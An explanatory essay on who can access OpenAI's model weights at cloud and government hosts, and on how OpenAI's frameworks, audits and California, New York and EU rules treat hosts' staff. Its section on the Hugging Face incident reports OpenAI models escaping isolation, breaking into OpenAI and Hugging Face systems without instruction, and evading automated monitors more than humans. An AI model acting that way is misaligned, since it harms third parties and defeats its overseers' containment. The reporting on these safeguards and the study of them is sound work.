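By late 2026, o3 was far behind the models that OpenAI sold to the public, and anyone could download open-weight models that were more capable. Someone who stole the Venado copy then would gain much less than someone who stole it in May 2025, when o3 was about a month old. The security of the arrangement will matter more if OpenAI brings a current model to the laboratory.

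Los Alamos will soon have two newer machines, Mission and Vision, that could host an OpenAI model. NNSA (2026) expects to fully deploy them in 2027 and 2028. Vox had reported that they would debut in summer 2026, one for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science. NNSA did not mention OpenAI in its announcement, so there is no public commitment to run OpenAI's models on either machine.

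Both machines will use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, so confidential computing could in principle hide a model's weights from the laboratory's administrators. But an isolated machine could not contact a key service at OpenAI, so the service would have to run inside the secure network, and OpenAI would need cleared staff there to keep control of it.

### OpenAI's other work with the Energy Department

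Most of OpenAI's work with the department doesn't appear to involve handing over weights. In December 2025, the two signed a memorandum of understanding, a framework for sharing information and discussing later agreements. It is part of their cooperation on the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI. OpenAI also held an event where more than 1,000 scientists from nine laboratories tried its models on problems from their own fields, which scientists can do with ordinary query access.

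The department's newer arrangements look similar. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists OpenAI among the companies contributing to a consortium for the Genesis Mission. Credits and software tools normally let people use a model on the company's own servers or in a commercial cloud.

In his letter to Congress, Lehane wrote that Venado "remains the exception" and that he wants arrangements like it to become more common. He compared computing power to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil, and asked for a supply of AI computers that is secure, "refreshable, and available under government control". If Congress agrees, more government sites could have their own copies of OpenAI's newest weights. Lehane also noted the need for "technical operators" but did not say whether they should work for OpenAI, a cloud company or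 the government.

### Classified military networks

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI reached an agreement on classified work with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) presents this arrangement quite differently from the laboratory one, as a "cloud-only deployment" with a "safety stack that we run". The safety stack is the set of protections around a model, including classifiers, which are programs that check requests and answers for forbidden uses.

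OpenAI also promised to send engineers with security clearances to help the government, and to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop". It said it would not supply models without safety training, or install models on "edge" devices (equipment in the field, such as drones). The contract lets the military use the models for "all lawful purposes", subject to limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI wrote that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

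OpenAI made the statement partly to defend the deal. The government had just fallen out with Anthropic over limits on military use, and OpenAI wanted to show that its own limits were stronger. It published some of the contract's language on permitted uses, but the public has only OpenAI's description of the cloud, the safety stack and the role of its staff.

"Cloud-only" deployment rules out drones, but the weights still have to be stored in the classified cloud that runs the model. OpenAI did not name that cloud, so the term does not identify who has the weights. According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, OpenAI's models were not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses. Microsoft already offered them in its classified clouds, so it was the most likely host at first. Amazon became a possible host after OpenAI and Microsoft amended their contract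 in April.

If so, the military probably doesn't hold the weights as Los Alamos does. A cloud company runs the machines, and the military sends requests to the model. OpenAI can then deal with a business partner if it wants to shut the model down, but the cloud company's cleared administrators may be able to access the weights.

OpenAI says the arrangement lets it "independently verify" that the military stays within the limits, partly by "running and updating classifiers". On a network cut off from the internet, it could do this only through people who work inside, so its ability to verify depends on the access those people have. OpenAI has not published how many there are, whether they can read the military's requests, or whether they can stop the model themselves.

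Even so, this promise is firmer than the one for Venado, where OpenAI offered consultations and did not publicly claim to run the protections. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that it had held back from "a contract for classified deployment" because its safeguards were not ready. By then, o3 had been running on a classified network at Los Alamos for about six months. Presumably OpenAI either meant military contracts or considered a few nuclear laboratories an easier case than the armed forces.

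On March 2, OpenAI added that military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use its services without a new agreement. That limit applies to OpenAI's contract and would not obviously cover models that Microsoft supplies to intelligence agencies under its own license.

The military also uses ChatGPT for unclassified work. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom version for a Defense Department platform with 3 million users. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the department approved it at the end of August after months of security testing. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that other federal agencies can use the GPT-5.6 models through a government-approved edition of ChatGPT. These services let officials query OpenAI's models, but they are not evidence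 that the government has the weights.

It is hard to learn what a government customer may ask OpenAI to change, as a dispute over one military contract shows. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a heavily redacted document that the government released after a lawsuit. The document calls for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not include it.

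The government's lawyer told the news organization that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the statement within hours. The request covered only final contracts, and none of the released files is marked as a draft. But OpenAI's denial is specific, and the government could disprove it by releasing the final text. For now, the document is good evidence that the military wanted a model that refused less often, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI agreed to supply one.

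A related document shows that both sides signed an expanded contract on February 6, three weeks before the agreement on classified networks. The disputed wording may therefore be unrelated to the models on those networks.

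## Whose staff OpenAI's security disclosures describe

Engineers at Microsoft, technicians at Oracle and administrators at Los Alamos can all get close to OpenAI's weights. OpenAI has published several documents about how it protects the weights, but most of them describe controls on its own researchers. Whether a rule also applies to outside staff often depends on terms such as "personnel" or "unreleased", which OpenAI doesn't explain much.

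### Multi-party approval on Azure

In its June 2024 post on research infrastructure, OpenAI wrote that researchers request access to the storage containing model weights through AccessManager, a service it built to manage internal permissions. Each resource has a policy that determines who must approve a request, and for weights it requires more than one person. Permission expires after a set period unless renewed. OpenAI also had GPT-4 suggest narrow roles so that people would not request more access than they needed.

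OpenAI wrote that these controls reduce the risk of "unauthorized internal access and employee account compromise", and they seem well suited to that. A hacker who steals a researcher's password still needs other people to approve a request for the weights, unless the researcher already has an active permission.

A Microsoft engineer who maintains the underlying storage system would have no reason to use AccessManager. She would request access under Microsoft's rules. OpenAI might be able to approve or reject the request as a customer, for example through Customer Lockbox, but otherwise its approvers would not see it.

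Encryption with a key that only OpenAI controls would be a better safeguard against her. OpenAI listed approvals, private network connections with Azure's login checks, limits on outgoing traffic, and detection as protections for weights, but not encryption. The list was probably incomplete, because OpenAI introduced it with "may include" and wrote that it was deliberately withholding details of the detection. OpenAI also wrote that research sometimes required exceptions to its security rules, with other controls to compensate.

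The post covers only the Azure systems OpenAI used at the time, seven months before it announced Stargate. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) was describing "strict access controls" for its training environments in general, which could include rented ones.

### A promise about every "individual or entity"

OpenAI made its broadest promise in a May 2025 security statement for OpenAI for Countries, its program for building AI infrastructure with foreign governments. It promised to oversee everyone with access to its "information systems, intellectual property, and models". It added, "No individual or entity will gain such access without our direct approval."

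On a broad reading, OpenAI has to approve each person by name. If Oracle wanted to give a new administrator in Abu Dhabi a login to a server with OpenAI's weights, it would need OpenAI's approval first. On a narrow reading, OpenAI can approve Oracle as an entity and leave Oracle to choose its own staff. The word "individual" would then cover people who deal with OpenAI directly, such as consultants.

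The narrow reading fits better with what OpenAI has done elsewhere. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in classified clouds where the government decides who gets a clearance, and Los Alamos presumably chooses the administrators of its own supercomputer. OpenAI may have approved both organizations, but it seems unlikely to have approved every cleared engineer by name.

The promise can't be completely literal, because hundreds of millions of people have access to OpenAI's models through ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not approve them individually. OpenAI must have meant a deeper kind of access, probably a login to the systems or the ability to copy the weights. A technician who replaces a power supply has neither, even though he can touch the server.

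It is also unclear whether the promise applies in the United States. OpenAI addressed the statement to partner countries, but wrote that "every OpenAI model deployment" is subject to a security framework that includes physical infrastructure. The sentence about individuals and entities has no geographic limit.

OpenAI also wrote in the statement that it reviews the risks of each new model before deploying it, a safeguard that doesn't depend on vetting anyone. It added that some advanced models may be too risky for certain environments, so it could decline to send its most dangerous models to a site whose staff it did not trust.

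### Security rules for the most dangerous models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how OpenAI handles models that could help someone cause severe harm, for example by making a biological weapon or automating cyberattacks. A model that reaches "High" capability in one of these areas needs the security controls listed in an appendix.

OpenAI doesn't specify whose staff most of those controls apply to. For example, it wrote that it must strictly limit access to High models, and it requires multi-person approval for changes to critical infrastructure. The login rule, however, applies to "employees", who must use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and managed devices that meet OpenAI's security standards. That describes someone with a company laptop, so "employees" almost certainly means OpenAI's own workforce.

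Two other provisions could apply to a host. OpenAI lists "physical and datacenter security" among its layers of defense, and it requires "continuous vetting and monitoring of third-party suppliers". Oracle is plainly a supplier, but the vetting requirement appears under a heading on the software supply chain, and vetting a company is different from vetting the employees it sends into the server room.

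The framework also has a section on misuse by customers, where OpenAI suggests giving more access to organizations it trusts more, for example by "releasing weights". It suggests identity checks and tailored usage policies for trusted organizations, but no security rules for the staff of an organization that receives the weights.

The level above High is "Critical". In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet written the security controls for that level, and it promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach that level, because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws. A week later, Amazon was selling GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock.

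Amazon therefore probably holds the weights of a model in OpenAI's most dangerous category. In August, OpenAI required its strictest safeguards for Astra, but that requirement applied to its own research environments. If Amazon has to meet a similar standard, the requirement must come from a contract or from later rules. OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

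### Microsoft as defender and as insider

In its April 2026 action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI called preventing unauthorized access to a model and its weights one of the most important safety controls for models with advanced hacking abilities. It said it was tightening security across its "research and production environments". This is broader than the 2024 post because production environments are the ones that serve customers.

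OpenAI also wrote that companies must take insiders as seriously as outside hackers. It said it was strengthening anomaly detection and "privileged-access governance", or control over administrators with unusually wide powers. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* mentions a dedicated insider-risk program.

A Microsoft storage engineer has this kind of privileged access. But an insider-risk program relies on records of what people do, and her actions would appear mainly in Microsoft's records. OpenAI could monitor her for unusual behavior only if Microsoft shared those records.

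The plan does mention Microsoft, as a partner that helps protect OpenAI's infrastructure and disrupt people who misuse OpenAI's technology. This makes sense because Microsoft knows a great deal about state-backed hackers. But some of that infrastructure is Microsoft's own, and the plan contains no rule for the Microsoft employees who run it. The plan mostly lists improvements under way and sets no specific requirements for anyone.

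### Three phrases and four people

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, partly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework contains OpenAI's most direct statements about who and what its security rules cover. Three phrases in it matter most for outside organizations, and each can be read broadly or narrowly.

OpenAI wrote that "Personnel (employees and contractors) are screened and subject to regular training". "Contractors" could mean only individuals who work under OpenAI's direction, such as an engineer from a staffing agency. It could also include any company that has a contract with OpenAI, such as Oracle, in which case the statement would cover Oracle's employees too.

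The narrow reading is much more natural. OpenAI can train an agency engineer who joins one of its teams, but it is unlikely to train everyone who maintains Azure's storage, most of whom also serve thousands of other customers.

"Unreleased model weights", which OpenAI protects with encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and multi-party approval, is harder to interpret. The phrase could mean the weights of models that customers can't use yet, or any weights that OpenAI hasn't published, even if the model is on sale. Only the second meaning covers GPT-6 Astra, a released model with unpublished weights.

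The broad reading is probably right. OpenAI has published the weights of its gpt-oss models, so it needs a way to distinguish those from the weights it keeps private. The framework also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has already deployed outside the company, so its main protections for weights would be unlikely to end when a model goes on sale. However, OpenAI used the same phrase in a June 2024 post about research systems, where the narrow reading fits well. The European code of practice that the framework is meant to satisfy may settle the question.

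The third phrase is "hosting infrastructure", which OpenAI says it physically secures with "access controls and inspections". The phrase could mean only the sites where OpenAI runs its own copies of its weights, or any site where the weights are stored, including Amazon's and the government's. Under either reading, these measures can keep someone out of a building, but they don't limit what an authorized person does inside or affect someone who works remotely.

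To see what difference the readings make, consider four people:

- A Microsoft engineer works remotely on the Azure storage that holds the weights of OpenAI's research models.
- An Oracle technician in Abilene replaces a network card in a server that OpenAI is using to train a new model.
- An administrator at Los Alamos, employed by the laboratory's contractor, Triad, configures the storage on Venado that holds o3.
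- An engineer from a staffing agency works from home on OpenAI's training software and reports to an OpenAI manager.

In the table, "both" means that the phrase applies on either reading.

| Person | "Personnel (employees and contractors)" | "Unreleased model weights" | "Hosting infrastructure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft storage engineer | Broad only | Both | Neither, because she works remotely |
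| Oracle technician | Broad only | Both | Both |
| Los Alamos administrator | Neither | Broad only | Broad only |
| OpenAI contractor | Both | Both | Neither, because he works remotely |

Only the OpenAI contractor clearly has to undergo OpenAI's screening and training. The Los Alamos administrator works for a contractor to the Energy Department, not OpenAI. She has probably had a far more thorough background check than OpenAI requires, but under the government's rules.

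The Microsoft engineer's case shows why the middle column needs to be read carefully. The files she looks after are unreleased model weights on any reading, and OpenAI protects them with multi-party approval. But that rule doesn't constrain her if she can reach the storage with Microsoft's permission alone. Encryption helps if OpenAI controls the key, but the framework does not specify who controls it. OpenAI's protection against her would be weaker still if she worked on the copy of Astra that Microsoft sells through Foundry, because those weights count as "unreleased" only on the broad reading.

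By "access controls and inspections", OpenAI may mean that it sends its own inspectors to Abilene, or it may mean the guards and entry rules that Oracle and Crusoe already have there. OpenAI would know much more about the Oracle technician if it sent its own inspectors.

### What OpenAI reported about the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with their safeguards reduced so the tests would show their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

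OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a prototype that OpenAI built for internal research and did not intend to release. Microsoft's claim to the prototype's weights is therefore weaker than it would be for a model OpenAI planned to sell.

OpenAI at first treated the incident mainly as a security problem. Its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* instead explained that, to solve hard tasks, the models had resorted to methods their developers did not want. The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's main findings, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also examined what the models had done. The two groups found that the models evaded automated security checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid people, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could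 have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI responded to this failure to contain a model mostly by strengthening containment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI also required stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model, and redesigned its research networks so that one compromised job or service could not open a route to the internet on its own.

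Automated monitors now look for signs that a model is stealing data or trying to defeat its safeguards. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. Those teams are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

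Some of these measures also make it harder for people to steal weights. If a job can't reach the internet, an employee can't use it to send a file out. OpenAI also said it was reducing "standing privileges", permissions that people or programs keep all the time, which leaves fewer accounts worth hijacking.

These controls protect much less against a host's staff. OpenAI can withdraw permissions it granted within its own systems, but not Oracle's control over the firmware, which comes from running the machines. Cutting a server off from the internet also doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

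In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed written safety arguments before a major training run continues, with guidelines on safeguards, operations and the investigation of misbehaving models. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that OpenAI's own models had tried to break out of their isolation, and had found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. OpenAI noted that these training and testing environments differ from those where customers use its released models.

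OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers research, internal use and external deployment, including released models. For external deployment, its stated aim is to protect against "misuse and misalignment at scale". Misuse includes a customer asking for help with a cyberattack, and the Hugging Face incident was an example of misalignment. A cloud company's engineer copying a model's weights is a different problem from either.

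### Possible reasons for the silence

No rule specifically for the staff of Microsoft, Oracle or Los Alamos appears in OpenAI's June 2024 post, May 2025 statement, Preparedness Framework security appendix, April 2026 plan, governance framework or August 2026 post. In its May 2024 post proposing six future security measures, OpenAI treated insiders in general as a threat that data center security should withstand. In its February 2026 account of the classified military agreement, OpenAI described the role of its own engineers with security clearances.

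System cards would be a natural place for more detail. OpenAI publishes one with each major model to describe its risks and safeguards, and the governance framework refers readers to them for details of its assessments. A sentence about Amazon's engineers in the Astra system card, for example, would be better evidence than the framework's general wording, because it would apply to a particular model and host.

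The simplest explanation for the omission is that OpenAI's contracts cover the hosts' staff. The May 2025 promise would make little sense otherwise, because OpenAI can't stop Oracle from giving someone a login unless Oracle has agreed to ask OpenAI first. OpenAI also has good reason to want such terms, and it is a large enough customer to get some of them. But the terms could require OpenAI to approve each administrator, or only require the host to follow its usual policies. Microsoft may have been able to insist on the weaker terms, since for years it was OpenAI's only cloud supplier.

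OpenAI may also be withholding details for security reasons, as it did with its detection methods in 2024. That is reasonable for the names of monitoring tools or the number of guards, but less justified for the basic rule on hosts' staff. Oracle publishes its policy on background checks, and Microsoft publishes how its reviewers get permission to see customers' prompts. OpenAI could say that it requires its hosts to screen everyone who can touch a server, and an attacker would learn very little. Naming the hosts would be more sensitive, because it could reveal where OpenAI trains its newest models.

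Alternatively, OpenAI's commitments may not cover the weights of models already on sale, which would explain why it has published no rules for the people who run o3 at Los Alamos or Astra on Bedrock. But this explanation depends on the narrow reading of "unreleased", which is probably the wrong one for the governance framework. It also can't explain why OpenAI has published none for Abilene, where Oracle's technicians work on machines that OpenAI has used to train models it had not yet released.

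OpenAI may regard a host's staff as the host's responsibility. In its October 2026 proposals on AI and cybersecurity, OpenAI asked governments to regulate "inference providers", defined as "services that host and run AI models". It wanted the law to require developers, inference providers and others to each secure "the systems they control". Under this approach, OpenAI would be responsible for its researchers and Amazon for the engineers who run Bedrock.

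That division is clear enough on Bedrock, where Amazon runs the whole service, but less so in Abilene, where several companies share one site. OpenAI might assume that Oracle screens everyone who works near the servers, while Oracle assumes that Crusoe has screened its own contractors. Each company could then secure its own systems even though nobody has screened the person who fixes a leak beside the racks.

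Contracts and a division of responsibility probably explain most of OpenAI's silence about its hosts' staff. If so, OpenAI screens its own employees and contractors, relies on its hosts to screen theirs, and has some contractual say over how they do it. The most important detail is how much say it has, which OpenAI has not published.

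## What audits and laws require about a host's staff

An auditor or regulator could find out how much say OpenAI has over its hosts' staff, but each examines only what the audit's scope or the law's wording covers. Most laws on weight security place duties on the company that trains a model and leave that company to deal with its hosts.

### The Oracle technician in a SOC 2 audit

SOC 2 is a type of security report that companies show to business customers. An outside accounting firm examines the controls around a system and judges them against criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months to a year.

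The audited company chooses which system the audit covers. OpenAI advertises a Type 2 report for its business products, such as its API and ChatGPT Enterprise. Customers want such a report mainly to learn whether their own data is safe, so it may not cover a cluster that OpenAI uses only for training.

In an audit report, a subservice organization is a supplier, such as Azure, whose controls the audited company relies on. Under the inclusive method, the auditor tests the supplier's controls along with the company's. The supplier has to cooperate and sign a statement about its controls, which a cloud company with thousands of customers will rarely do for one of them. Under the carve-out method, the auditor leaves out the supplier's controls, and the report lists what the supplier is assumed to do.

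Suppose OpenAI ordered a SOC 2 audit of its servers in Abilene, where an Oracle technician replaces network cards. Under the inclusive method, the auditor might ask Oracle for a list of everyone who could enter the server rooms that year and pick 25 names. If the technician were among them, the auditor would check that Oracle had vetted her before issuing her badge and that someone had approved her access. The auditor would apply Oracle's own rules, so if those required only one criminal-record check before hiring, that check would be enough, although it falls short of RAND's third security level.

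Under the carve-out method, OpenAI's auditor would never see the name of the worker who fixes a leaking pipe beside the racks. The audit report would instead contain an assumption, for example that Oracle lets only authorized people into its data centers. OpenAI would still have to monitor Oracle, which companies usually do by reading the supplier's own SOC 2 report. But Oracle's auditor might have visited a different building, and Oracle's report could also carve out Crusoe. Both reports might then cover the worker only through an assumption.

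Auditors normally use the carve-out method for large cloud companies, so OpenAI's auditor probably uses it for Azure. OpenAI's SOC 2 report has to state which method was used, but companies normally share these reports only with customers and others who agree to keep them confidential.

### ISO 27001 and the contract with the host

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To be certified, a company has to show an outside auditor that it identifies its risks and has a working system for dealing with them. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls, and the company records which ones it uses and why it leaves out the rest.

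Several of these controls concern suppliers. The company should put security terms in its contracts with them, check on their work, and set rules for the cloud services it uses. According to the standard's accompanying guidance, when a supplier provides workers, the contract should also include screening requirements for them.

If OpenAI followed that guidance in Abilene, its contract would require Oracle to screen the technician. The standard doesn't specify how thorough the screening must be, so a single check before hiring could be enough. A certificate also covers only the products and sites in its scope. OpenAI advertises ISO 27001 certification for its business products, which is good evidence that it has rules for suppliers but weak evidence about who can touch a training server.

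### California: a duty to publish and to comply

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

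A large developer has to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". A host's employees must be one or the other, so the developer can't leave them out just because they work for another company. But the law covers them only as a possible threat. It places no duty on them or their employer, and the developer decides what precautions to take against them.

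The developer also has to comply with its own framework. If it doesn't, or if it makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The ambiguous wording in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework therefore matters legally. If a Microsoft engineer could copy research weights without the multi-party approval that OpenAI describes, OpenAI might have broken its framework, though it might argue that the rule covered only its own staff. The law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, which would help OpenAI if the wording can be read both ways.

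OpenAI may redact the framework to protect trade secrets or security, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why. So if OpenAI had redacted a rule for hosts' staff from the framework, readers should normally be able to see that something was missing. They would see no sign of a rule that OpenAI keeps only in its contracts. OpenAI has also written that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements, so the framework need not contain everything it does.

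The law doesn't define "unreleased". It defines "model weight" separately, which suggests that "unreleased" describes the weights and not the model. The legislature also had the word "deploy" for making a model available to others, and could have used it to refer to models not yet deployed. On the other hand, the law elsewhere uses "release date" for the day a model comes out. The clause probably still covers the private weights of a model that is already on sale, such as GPT-6 Astra on Amazon's servers.

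The definition of "deploy" could also make a transfer of weights public. Before it deploys a new frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report with the model's intended uses and, if the developer is large, a summary of its risk assessments. Deploying includes making the model available to a third party for use or copying, so OpenAI might have to publish a report if it gave Microsoft the weights of a research model that it never planned to sell. Sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it is exempt, and the report wouldn't have to name Microsoft. Still, a transparency report on a model that nobody could buy would strongly suggest that an outside organization had received it.

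The rules on incidents are much narrower. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury or leads to one of the catastrophes the law describes. If a technician sold a copy to a foreign government and nobody was hurt, OpenAI might not have to report it. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027.

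The law also has a gap at government sites, because it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If OpenAI's agreement for Los Alamos or its military contract contained conflicting terms about who may handle the weights, those terms would override the law.

### New York: more detail, starting in January 2027

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* still listed that effective date in late October 2026.

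The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's clause on unreleased weights word for word. The main difference is in the text before that clause, where California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" weight security and New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" weight security. OpenAI's sentence about screening "employees and contractors" may satisfy California's law, but it is harder to call detailed because so many of the people near the weights work for neither OpenAI nor a staffing agency.

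New York also lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services write rules, including new reporting and publication requirements. The office could therefore ask developers, without another law, to explain how they deal with hosts. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, though the theft of weights again counts as an incident only if someone is hurt or a catastrophe follows.

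The law also requires a large, privately held developer to file a statement naming anyone who owns 5% or more of it. OpenAI would have to list Microsoft as an owner, but it wouldn't have to list who has copies of its weights. The law leaves a developer free to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. If an Oracle employee stole a model, OpenAI could blame Oracle, even though the law gives Oracle no duties as a host.

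An earlier version of New York's act protected contractors and subcontractors, as well as employees, from retaliation for reporting safety concerns, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). An Oracle technician who was punished for reporting unlocked server rooms might have had a claim under that section, but the final version drops it. California still protects some whistleblowers, but only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably excludes a technician who replaces network cards.

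The first version also required an independent audit every year, with a redacted report for the public, but Cooley notes that the final version dropped this too. An earlier draft of California's bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), included yearly audits from 2030, but the legislature removed them before the bill passed. So neither state makes OpenAI hire someone to check whether its hosts' staff are covered in practice.

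In May 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced two bills that would restore some of this. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) would require the new office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028. The second bill, introduced the same day, deals with checks by outside verifiers. The standards would bind developers, not hosts, but a standard could, for example, require a developer to have every host screen its staff.

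### The European Union: where the weights are and who could reach them

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may show compliance in other ways. The rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

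OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all signed the Code, but each signatory commits to protecting "their models". Amazon's commitment covers the models it develops and doesn't obviously cover OpenAI's weights on Bedrock.

The Code is much more specific about storage than either state law. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Code requires providers to prevent unauthorized copying of weights to unmanaged devices and unauthorized access to weights in transport and in storage. Under the Code, a provider should also keep track of where its weights are stored. OpenAI's record should therefore include every host site that stores its weights, though the Code doesn't require OpenAI to publish that record.

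Providers must also limit physical access to data centers to "required personnel only" and have the sites inspected for unauthorized people and devices. This rule applies wherever the weights are, regardless of who employs the staff, so it covers an Oracle technician in Abilene if OpenAI's weights are in the building. OpenAI's promise of "access controls and inspections" at its hosting infrastructure closely follows this part of the Code, which makes it more likely that the promise was meant to include rented sites.

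The Code requires background checks on employees and contractors who have or might get access to the weights. Like OpenAI's framework, it leaves unclear who counts as a contractor, but its definition of insider threats favors a broad reading. The definition covers hostile acts by people "with access to sensitive organisational resources", whoever employs them. The main category of outside attacker is limited to groups that start with no access to their target. A Microsoft engineer who maintains the storage that holds OpenAI's weights already has access, so she fits the insider category much better. OpenAI could still argue for a narrower reading, because the Code's examples of insiders, such as senior managers and disgruntled employees, all seem to come from inside the company.

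A signatory has to protect a model, whether or not it is on sale, until the signatory makes the weights publicly available for download or securely deletes them. So in Europe, at least, OpenAI's duties don't end when a model reaches customers. They continue for GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock, but they may well have ended for the copy of o3 at Los Alamos, because the Code exempts a model once it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

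CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's chapter on safety and security goes far beyond current industry practice. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. They can also remove details that would weaken security. The Commission's AI Office gets the fuller versions, so European officials may already know more than the public about how OpenAI deals with its hosts.

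| | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | Voluntary, but the act behind it is enforceable |
| Who has the duties? | The developer | The developer | The developer, if it signs |
| Does it reach a host's staff? | Only as a threat to be described | Only as a threat to be described | Yes for entry to buildings, probably for background checks |
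| Does it cover models on sale? | Probably | Probably | Yes, with an exemption for outclassed models |
| What must be public? | A framework, with redactions | A detailed framework, with redactions | Summaries, where needed |

### When a host becomes a developer

A host that changes a model can take on legal duties of its own. Both state laws count computing power used for later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning as well as for the original training. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether New York's law covers them as a result.

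Microsoft is the obvious case, since its license appears to let it build on OpenAI's models. If it retrained one heavily enough, the result could count as Microsoft's own frontier model, and Microsoft would have to describe how it protects the weights. The effect of a small change is less clear. The law could be read to add Microsoft's few days of fine-tuning to the months of computing OpenAI had already done, which would make almost any customized copy a new frontier model. A more cautious reading would count only Microsoft's own computing.

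### Laws and proposals that put duties on hosts

Some general security laws apply to hosts directly. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 requires cloud and data center companies to manage security risks, including those from their staff. Detailed rules from 2024 require them to check the backgrounds of employees whose roles call for it. The rules don't mention model weights, but checking the people who maintain a server helps protect whatever is on it. The rules would matter much more for a European site that held OpenAI's models than for one in Texas.

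In the United States, cloud companies accept similar duties when they sell to the government. Microsoft must screen staff for its government cloud as a condition of its federal approval. Those rules exist to protect government data, and they don't apply to the same model when it runs in Microsoft's commercial data centers.

Broader American attempts to regulate the hosts of advanced AI have not lasted. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a frontier model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the most advanced private weights to many countries and set security conditions for some data centers abroad. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies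 had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule.

OpenAI has made two sets of proposals. In one, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), it asked Congress for a national law modeled on the ones in California and New York and on Illinois's SB 315. Companies would have to protect "unreleased model weights" against insiders as well as hackers, and report unauthorized access to sensitive weights. According to OpenAI's summary, they would have to report it even if no one was hurt. Large developers would also have to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow their frameworks, a requirement that California and New York both removed.

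An auditor with that job might well ask whether multi-party approval applies to Azure's engineers. But the audit would be of OpenAI, so the auditor might have to choose, as in a SOC 2 audit, whether to test a host's controls or take them on trust. OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. New York's requirement for detail could then disappear unless Congress copied it.

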